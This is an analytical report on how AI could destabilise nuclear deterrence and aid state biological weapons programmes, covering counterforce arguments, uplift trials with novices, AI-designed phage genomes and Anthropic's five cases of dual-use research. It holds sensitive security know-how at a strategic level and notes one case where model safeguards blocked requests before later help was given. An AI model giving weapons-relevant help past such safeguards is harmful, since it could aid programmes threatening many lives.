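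Nuclear states run several separate networks that use different frequencies and software, and some of their equipment isn't digital. They will also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems. An attacker would probably need to stay inside a network undetected for a long time, and could not test its malicious code on the real target because the test might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model built from whatever its spies had learned. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation, given Britain's sealed letters to submarine commanders and Russia's Perimeter system.

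The greater danger may be that the victim discovers the intrusion. An intruder often needs the same access to read messages as to block them, so the victim can't easily tell whether it has found a spy or a saboteur. During a conventional war, an intrusion into a network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders could look like preparation for a disarming strike, even if the intruder only wanted to disrupt troop movements.

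Physical attacks near command centres raise the same problem. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing a Pakistani institute, that the missiles had AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls this an attack on nuclear weapons infrastructure, while Su and colleagues say only that the base was near the command centres, a distinction an officer would have struggled to make in 45 seconds.

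### Left of launch

Military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping a missile before it flies, because preparations come to the left of the launch on a timeline. The methods include bombing the launcher, jamming its communications and sabotaging its parts or software. The Atlantic Council (2017) argued for such attacks on regional missiles, because defenders who wait for the launch may face more missiles than they can shoot down. The US military has funded research on using machine learning to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing a nuclear launch.

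Fetter and Sankaran point out that tracking launchers can be dangerous even when it isn't continuous. If an attacker can see that launchers are about to leave their bases, it may decide to strike while they are still there. Knowing this, their owner has a reason to move them earlier or fire them sooner. Striking launchers at their bases is appealing against a small arsenal, but it requires a leader to act on preparations that may be defensive.

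Shared errors help an attacker most when they come from sabotage. A hidden flaw in a part used by every missile of one type could disable them all at once. But the attacker could not be sure the flaw would work when needed, and could not use it to deter anyone, because revealing it would let the enemy fix it. A state that suspects sabotage doesn't know how many of its missiles would fly, and may build more of them or a second type.

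### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike only if few weapons survive it. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the American homeland defence has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96%, if their errors were independent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, but at four interceptors per warhead the defence could engage only 11, with about a 63% chance of stopping all of them.

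AI could help to predict a missile's path and to separate warheads from decoys, which are usually cheaper to build than extra interceptors. But a model needs good data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy has good reason to hide them or stage misleading tests. Some new weapons, such as hypersonic glide vehicles, also fly at altitudes of only 40 to 50 kilometres, and the American interceptors that defend large areas can't engage anything below 100 kilometres.

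Interceptors in orbit could attack missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads and decoys. This phase lasts only three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) assesses American plans for such a system using the "absentee ratio", which compares the total number of interceptors with the number within reach at any moment. If, for illustration, one in 500 were within reach, a system of 100,000 interceptors would have 200 available against missiles launched together from one region.

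Pimpale argues that AI could make even a system of that size affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s, and suggests that an interceptor might eventually cost $100,000. A rival without advanced AI would still pay $1 million for each missile, which would then be ten times what the defender pays to stop it.

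A tenfold cut in costs looks difficult on his own figures. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 31–51% of their costs, mostly for building and launching rockets. To reach a tenth of their current total, they would have to cut those remaining costs by about 70–80%. He expects some of that reduction, because specialised parts often cost far more than their materials, but much of the saving would have to come from factories, testing and suppliers.

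### The dispute over assured retaliation

Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) makes the best-known argument that second-strike forces are becoming vulnerable. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, as with silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles are defeating hardening and better sensors are defeating hiding. Greater accuracy would also let an attacker use smaller warheads with much less fallout, which might weaken a leader's moral objection to striking. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal. Pimpale's argument extends theirs by adding that a lead in AI would pay for the sensors and interceptors.

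The sceptics mostly accept that sensors are improving. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that an attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at about the same time, without having fully rehearsed the attack and against an enemy trying to hide. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, writes in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI can help states deceive their enemies as well as find them.

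Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the defending state can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each side to answer the other's improvements, as both did in the Cold War, while Pimpale imagines a lead so large that the weaker side can't keep up. The sceptics have the better argument about mobile launchers, because nets, decoys and faster lorries don't require advanced AI. A state with few submarines, weak cyber defences or little money has more reason to worry.

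The sceptics' demand for near-certainty also applies best to an attack launched outside a crisis. A leader who expects a nuclear attack may strike first with much less certainty of success. In the earlier example, about ten of the 100 launchers survive an attack with *k* = 0.9. Their missiles could be aimed at the largest cities, so they might do perhaps 40% of the damage that all 100 would have done. On the simple model, striking first would look better to a leader who put the chance of an enemy attack above 40%. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it made a disarming strike safe for the attacker.

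### When states believe that they are vulnerable

A government decides how to protect its forces on the basis of what it thinks a rival can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats beliefs about technological progress as a separate influence on the risks that states take. These beliefs are hard to correct, because a state that can track launchers will hide its methods, and one that can't may prefer to let its rivals wonder. The likely responses all have costs, whether or not the fear is justified:

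- **Launch on warning.** A state that fires its missiles before incoming warheads land doesn't need them to survive, but a false alarm from its sensors could then start a war.
- **Dispersal.** Moving launchers out of their bases makes them harder to hit. It can also look like preparation for an attack, and crews would be handling live weapons on public roads.
- **Larger arsenals.** If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, raising their number from 100 to 300 cuts the chance that none survives from 37% to 5%. The rival sees 200 new missiles.

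Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared for their mobile launchers as AI improved American reconnaissance. China has since built many more silos, and American officials say it may be moving towards launch on warning. A retired Chinese officer has claimed that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. But Su and colleagues say that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts, and a state could want more silos for many other reasons.

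The United States has the safest submarines, yet a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended mobile land-based missiles in case AI and other advances made the submarines easier to find. If the United States built these missiles, Russia and China would have to account for a larger American force, even though Sanchez's findings suggest that the danger to the submarines is remote.

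Some protective measures are less alarming to a rival. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing a few large warning and communications satellites with hundreds of small ones, which would be much harder for an enemy to destroy. Better sensors around a submarine bastion or more decoys for launchers also help weapons survive without adding warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. These options matter more now because either country is free to respond to fears about AI by deploying more missiles.

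## What AI adds to a state's biological weapons effort

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which AI can't supply. Biological weapons have no comparable bottleneck, because medical laboratories use much of the same equipment. More of the difficulty lies in knowledge and skill, where language models and biological design tools might help.

Most public experiments on whether AI helps people develop biological weapons have tested beginners, with terrorists in mind. A state already has laboratories, money and trained scientists, so AI would have to add to what the state can do with these.

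### From plan to weapon

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. That pathway has five broad stages.

| Stage | What limits a state | What limits a small group | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Secrecy, and finding a military use for the weapon | Knowing what is feasible | Reading the literature, drafting plans |
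| Design | Predicting how anything new would behave | Expertise | Biological design tools, data analysis |
| Production | Working reliably without accidents or attention | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials | Advice when something goes wrong |
| Testing | Realistic trials are dangerous and hard to hide | Mostly out of reach | Simulation, up to a point |
| Delivery | Reliability, and the safety of its own side | Engineering skill | General engineering help |

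A state has more resources than a terrorist group at every stage, but its task is harder. A terrorist group might settle for a crude weapon, whereas military commanders would want to know what a weapon does before relying on it. These are rough judgements, and the balance would vary from one weapon to another.

A simple model shows why the same AI could matter differently to the two. Let *s* be the chance of getting through a stage. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is

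*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅.

Nobody knows the real values, so the ones below are invented.

| | Planning | Design | Production | Testing | Delivery | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04% |
| Small group, if AI doubles every chance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3% |
| State | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 14% |
| State, if AI perfects planning and design | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |

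AI multiplies the group's chance of success by 32 and the state's by only 1.3, but the state's chance rises by about four percentage points and the group's by little more than one. A small multiple can therefore matter for a capable programme. A state can also keep trying after a failure, so AI might save it years without much changing its chance of eventual success.

### Skill learned by practice

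People who doubt that AI will make much difference usually point to tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: expert judgement that a specialist could explain but usually doesn't, physical skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge shared by a team whose members have learned to work together.

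Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, writes in an essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that this kind of knowledge mattered in past weapons programmes run by states and other groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s killed nobody. It turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Iraq had the resources of a state and had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the Gulf War of 1991, but specialists later judged that the weapons would have spread the agents poorly.

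The Soviet Union had more success, but even there written instructions were not enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 history *Barriers to Bioweapons* describes how a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, needed experienced staff from older sites and years of work to reproduce a process the Soviet programme already used elsewhere.

These cases don't isolate tacit knowledge as the cause. Aum was badly managed, and Iraq was in a hurry. Secrecy slowed every program, because scientists who can't discuss their work can't learn from one another. Most researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

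AI might ease that last problem. A scientist in a secret programme could ask a model questions that he could not put to a colleague at a conference. A foreign company might notice if he used its service, but he could instead run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on his own computers. Guerra's team at RAND found that the open-weight models it tested were nearly as capable as the leading commercial ones.

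How long tacit knowledge takes to acquire depends on the skill. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, estimate:

- days to weeks for basic manual techniques;
- weeks to months for running a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures;
- months to years for adapting a procedure to local conditions;
- years for diagnosing failures that nobody has documented.

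They think people who call tacit knowledge a barrier group the first of these with the last. Abi Olvera, a writer on AI policy, disagrees. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working under someone experienced, and notes that even measuring small amounts of liquid can take a student more than 50 attempts.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a state, because it can hire people who learned the basic skills at university. It would have more trouble finding people who know how to turn an agent into a weapon. The veterans of the Soviet weapons program are old or dead, and what they never wrote down is not in any model's training data.

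### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, language models were scoring high on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this for the non-profit Active Site in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the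 internet.

Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals and a list of available materials, but no instructions and no teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using language models. Assessors did not know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

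| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion the team assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main measure. But with nine successes in total, only a very large effect would have shown up. The team later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

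Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a slight disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling, though the team put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

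The language models seem to have helped with some tasks and not with others, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.42 by itself for each stage of a real effort, which would give almost a sixfold gain over five stages. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32.

The models' clearest benefit was helping participants get started. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Even so, their confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

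The completion rates could overstate or understate the danger. A real attempt would be harder, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the models date from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

### Why the beginners failed

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that these errors mattered more than the first analysis showed.

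Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked closely at one task. Participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and the right method for joining them before starting any laboratory work. Of the 77 participants with LLMs, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main problem.

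But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and, according to their notebooks, used them. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people careful enough to choose the right components were probably also more careful in the lab. Still, bad advice explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

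AI has already shown a larger effect in tests that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave beginners biology problems on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of four tests.

Beginners using AI models also did worse than the models alone on many of the tests. On one widely used virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22%, beginners with models 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%. Most of the beginners tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers. Someone who doesn't know the subject has no good way to choose between conflicting answers and may well reject the right one.

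Even a large gain in laboratory skill might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, but it suggests that they expected other obstacles to remain.

### Viral genomes designed by AI

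Biological design tools probably matter more to a state than to beginners, because a state can make and test the designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. The two institutions described this as the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

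Bacteriophages don't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics. The result shows that a model can write a whole working genome, which is harder than altering one protein, but not that a model could do the same for a virus that infects humans. Many phages are very simple, while pox viruses have around 200 genes.

Phages are also far easier to test than human viruses. Researchers can put a candidate in a dish of bacteria and see whether the bacteria die. A dish can't show how a human virus would behave in a person or spread through a population, and animal experiments give only an approximate answer. Anyone designing a human virus would therefore have much less feedback for correcting the model's mistakes.

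Computing power would not hold a state back much. Design models can be small compared with language models, and the quality of their biological data matters more than their size. A state with its own collections of pathogens and unpublished experiments might therefore have an advantage that outsiders couldn't see.

### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies distinguish between helping a beginner make a known weapon and helping an expert make a new one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates the first risk "High" and the second "Critical". For a state with competent staff, the main concern is that AI could help them make a new weapon.

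Companies have worried for longer about the help AI could give people with little training. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help such people develop biological weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of giving sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. The evidence for its current models is uncertain, so the company put stronger restrictions on the most capable ones. These restrictions are a precaution and do not show that the models can help to build a new weapon.

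Developers are struggling to find tests that could settle the matter. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many existing test questions no longer reveal anything new about the models. Models have recently improved mostly on the hardest questions, which researchers think are the most relevant to real dangers.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests that OpenAI used in November 2026. In one, a model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it must invent new methods of computational biology, and in a third it has to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

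These tests come closer to what a state's scientists would want from AI. But the first has only 21 experiments, so if a model predicted 70% of them correctly, its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Everyday laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and a simulated laboratory leaves out much of this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* therefore introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

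### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support a weapon. Such cases give some evidence of whether people would use a model for a weapon, which test scores can't show. As far as the company knows, no other private company had published evidence of this kind.

| Subject of the research | Link to a state | Claude's part |
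|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Safeguards blocked the original requests; later, help with editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | None specified | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| How pox viruses resist immune defences | State-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
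| A catalogue of animal venoms, and software to improve on them | State-supported programme | Help with developing both |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | National research programme | Research help and progress reports |

The first case worried Anthropic most because of the combination of the research subject and where the work would be done. The grant application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic later found signs that the research had gone beyond a proposal. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports.

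Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" do significant dual-use research and want American AI for it. It does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude.

That more modest claim is plausible, but the facts also fit peaceful explanations. An army might study a mosquito-borne virus because its soldiers catch it. The pox researchers were trying to weaken the virus, and the venom researchers were looking for painkillers. Even the progress reports might have been vague to keep a discovery from competitors. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

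The help was mostly in planning, analysis and writing. Anthropic judged that Claude's contribution to the bird flu research was limited and largely clerical, partly because the researcher had access only to Anthropic's weaker models. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist some tedious work, but the laboratory work remains. Claude helped more with design in the two toxin and venom projects. The safeguards allowed most of that work because Anthropic had built them to stop beginners from making known weapons.

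Only Anthropic holds the conversations. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, saying that naming them could put the scientists at risk. This is a fair reason, but outside biologists therefore can't judge whether the research was as worrying as the company thought. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the conclusion, since it argues that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities through programmes for trusted users, and it would run such a programme itself. It shared its findings on the first case with government authorities, who may be able to check some of them.

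The cases can't show how common such work is either. Anthropic chose notable examples from the activity it had detected on its own service, and it would not see a programme that used a downloaded model.

### Has AI removed the need for experts?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to make a bomb, and to the many published accounts of how scientists have produced viruses. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged their instructions accurate. They conclude that existing models can guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

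Vogel thinks the possibility of AI-enabled biological weapons "remains distant". Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. A scientist has to work out why an experiment failed and what to change, which can't be learned from textbooks alone.

Much of the disagreement is about how much of an expert's skill can be put into words. The trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher. That fits the view that beginners can pick up basic skills quickly. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory and materials provided, so accurate text clearly does not guarantee a finished product.

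Brent and McKelvey's evidence comes from conversations with models, which can't show what someone following the instructions would achieve. The bomb is also an imperfect comparison, because living material varies and dies in ways that chemicals don't. But Brent and McKelvey's critics have a weaker case than they did in 2025, because some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill were caused by bad advice, which AI developers have been correcting.

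On the present evidence, Vogel's side is more convincing about production and testing, but Brent and McKelvey are right that inexperience is becoming less of a protection. Neither argument settles what a state would gain. A state's scientists already have most of the skills that the trial's participants lacked, so a model that explains basic techniques would add little. But they can also recognise a wrong answer, ask a more precise question and test a suggestion quickly. Hong and colleagues think this may be why trained researchers have reported good results with AI assistants when the beginners in their trial did not.

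A state programme also has years rather than eight weeks, and can train models on its own data. Researchers could learn more from a trial in which experienced teams, some with AI and some without, spent several months on an unfamiliar but harmless problem. They should measure how long the teams take and how many experiments they need, since most teams might succeed eventually.

AI could help a state most by reliably predicting which experiments will work, so that its scientists run fewer of them. A model that drafts documents quickly would help much less. Suppose a team spends 30% of its time on reading, planning and analysis, and 70% in the laboratory. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. If better predictions also halve the number of experiments, it takes 38% as long.

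The gain would also differ between states. A country with a large biotechnology industry could already assemble a capable team, though AI might let it use fewer people and so keep the secret more easily. A poor country with few trained biologists might struggle, as the trial participants did, to tell good advice from bad. AI could make the biggest difference to a state in between, with money, secure laboratories and competent scientists but few specialists in the fields it needs.

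## Why biological instability differs from nuclear instability

Nuclear instability comes mostly from the fear of acting too late, while biological instability comes mostly from not knowing what other states are doing in their laboratories. A state that learns a rival can track its missile launchers may feel it has only days to act. But if a state used AI to help build a biological weapon, its rivals might not find out for years.

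### The two kinds of weapon compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | No general ban binds the nine states that have them | Nearly every state has renounced them by treaty |
| Capable actors | Nine states, and some others that could build them | More than 100 states, by a 1993 estimate |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Skill |
| Visibility of preparations | Large plants, test explosions, missile bases | Little that a vaccine factory would not also have |
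| Speed of effects | Seconds to minutes for blast and heat | Usually days |
| Naming the attacker | Quick, if the weapon came on a missile | Slow, and it may fail |
| Control after use | Blast ends at once, though fallout drifts | Poor if the disease is contagious |
| Does retaliation deter? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Only an attacker who expects the victim to identify it |

The legal ban on biological weapons limits what states can openly threaten. A nuclear-armed state can parade its missiles, but a member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that announced a biological arsenal would be admitting a violation. Secrecy also has a military purpose, because an enemy that knows which disease to expect can prepare treatments. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, describes two deterrents that were useless because the adversary did not know about them. In the late 1960s, North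 Korea reportedly behaved aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response, but the United States did not know it had any. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The missile commanders could launch on their own authority if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States did not learn of this until 1995.

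The estimate of 100 capable states comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on science. Far fewer states seem to want biological weapons. According to Koblentz, the number suspected of developing them rose from four in 1972 to 13 thirty years later. The Office of Technology Assessment also estimated that a plant for making uranium or plutonium for weapons would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a simple plant for growing biological agents would cost $10 million. Skill is harder to acquire than a plant, as Iraq found, but inspectors can't measure and secure it as they can uranium.

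Preparations for biological warfare are hard to detect, and intelligence agencies have badly underestimated some programmes and overestimated others. American and British agencies doubled their estimate of Soviet biological weapons facilities after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected in 1989. American intelligence missed Iraq's main production plant before the 1991 war, then wrongly believed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq's programme was even larger than in 1991. After the invasion, the CIA described two trailers found in Iraq as the strongest evidence yet of a hidden programme, while other government analysts thought the trailers had been used to make hydrogen for weather balloons.

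Most diseases take days to produce symptoms, which gives doctors time to treat people before they become seriously ill but also hides when and where an attack took place. The attacker can't be sure of the result, since weather affects how an agent spreads. It can protect its own side to some extent by choosing a disease that does not pass between people, but it can't control how far a contagious one spreads.

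Satellites can show where a missile came from, though a nuclear bomb smuggled in by ship would be much harder to trace. A biological attack may not even look like one. Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times, and nobody noticed until the sect's leaders went on trial years later. (The agents were harmless versions, so there were no victims to investigate.)

Scholars disagree about whether biological weapons could deter an attack. Susan Martin, a political scientist, argued in 2002 that they would let even small states discourage great powers from intervening against them. Koblentz accepts that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one in the right conditions, but points out that a state retaliating after a surprise attack can't choose the conditions. The enemy may also have vaccinated its people. Koblentz's argument is more convincing, because a second-strike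 force deters an enemy only if the enemy can count on what it will do.

### How AI could make each kind of instability worse

The usual argument about nuclear weapons goes like this:

1. AI shortens the time for a decision or exposes nuclear forces to attack.
2. A leader therefore fears losing those forces.
3. Acting early would save weapons that waiting would lose.
4. So the leader fires first, or takes precautions that push the other side towards firing.

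The evidence on whether nuclear weapons are becoming easier to find is mixed, since sensors are improving but decoys are cheap and submarines remain hard to find. A state with most of its weapons on submarines at sea would save few of them by acting early. But leaders can fear a first strike even when they have little evidence for it. An American first-strike plan that Washington had only examined probably contributed to Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba.

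The claim that a frightened leader will fire is the hardest to test, because no state has ever used nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. There is much better evidence that frightened leaders take precautions, as China did when it put its forces on alert in 1969. Judging by the historical record, AI is more likely to cause alerts and larger arsenals than a deliberate first strike, though an alert makes an accidental strike more likely.

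The biological argument is about suspicion:

1. AI makes work on biological weapons cheaper.
2. AI makes that work harder to tell from defence.
3. States therefore suspect each other more.
4. They hedge by doing secret work of their own.

Nobody has measured how much AI would help an experienced state team, and trials with beginners don't settle the question. There is better evidence that weapons work is hard to tell from defensive work. A team that does more of its design on computers may need fewer tests and less material, leaving less that a spy or satellite might notice. Even Anthropic, which could read its users' conversations, did not claim to know whether the scientists in its five cases intended any harm. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, think AI could help verify compliance with the BWC but could also help a violator deceive those who check.

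Even without AI, some members of the BWC continue to suspect one another of developing weapons or the means to make them, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Official writing about biotechnology adds to the suspicion. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs quotes a 2020 Chinese military textbook that calls biotechnology "a brand-new territory for the expansion of national security", and notes that Vladimir Putin predicted in 2012 that weapons based on new science, including genetics, would surpass nuclear ones. Neither statement announces a weapon, but a rival's planners can easily infer one from it.

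The clearest historical case of hedging comes from the Second World War. Adolf Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, but the Allies misread German intentions and rushed to build their own defences and weapons. Other cases are less clear. Soviet officials seem to have believed that American biodefence was a cover for weapons work, but they may also have seen a chance to get ahead. Iraq claimed in 1995 that its weapons were for deterrence, but UN inspectors then found evidence that it had planned to use them in surprise attacks. A state caught with a programme has an incentive to blame its rivals, so it is unknown how many programmes began as hedges.

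The argument also has a gap, because a state that suspects its neighbour of making biological weapons gains little by making its own if they are a poor deterrent. Koblentz expects biological weapons to appeal mainly to states that want to overturn the existing order by force. Other states could rely on conventional or nuclear weapons, as the United States did after 1969, or study the threat to defend against it. Defensive research is probably the most common form of hedging, and it can alarm a rival nearly as much as a weapon would.

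### The biodefence security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their response leaves everyone worse off. Biodefence is an unusually bad case because scientists may need a sample of the threat to test a vaccine or detector, and a laboratory that builds a threat to study it looks the same from outside as one preparing to use it. Malet (2012) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's permission for defensive research allowed rival states to step up work on dangerous microbes after the ban, just as genetic engineering was becoming available.

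On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three kinds of secret American work. The Defense Department and the CIA had sponsored:

- the construction of a small plant that could produce biological agents;
- tests of bomblets built to a Soviet design;
- a project to engineer a strain of the anthrax bacterium.

The agencies replied that all of it was defensive and therefore legal. Each project did address a reasonable question for a defender, such as how easily someone could build a plant unnoticed, or how well a Soviet bomblet would have worked. But together the projects covered an agent, a place to make it and a device to spread it. Koblentz writes that this combination, and the secrecy, raised doubts at home and abroad about American commitment to the treaty.

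The bomblets were the hardest part to defend, because the BWC's exception for protective purposes applies to biological agents but not to weapons designed for hostile use. American officials could answer that they had built their copies only for testing, but they would hardly have accepted that answer from Iraq.

The timing made matters worse, because six weeks earlier the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the BWC. Its officials said that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose commercial and defence secrets. This was a serious objection, and many supporters of inspections conceded that inspections could not reliably detect violations. But foreign governments now knew that Washington had kept secret some work of the kind inspectors would have asked about. Some of that work was also missing from the annual declarations the United States made to the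 UN to reassure other states.

A leader's sincere assurances may be false, because leaders don't always know what their own programmes are doing. Some of the American projects had not been reported to the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered an end to the weapons work of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian Soviet organisation. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, got a loophole added to the order that let funding continue, then kept the order from his institute directors. If Gorbachev had told Washington that the work was over, he might have believed it.

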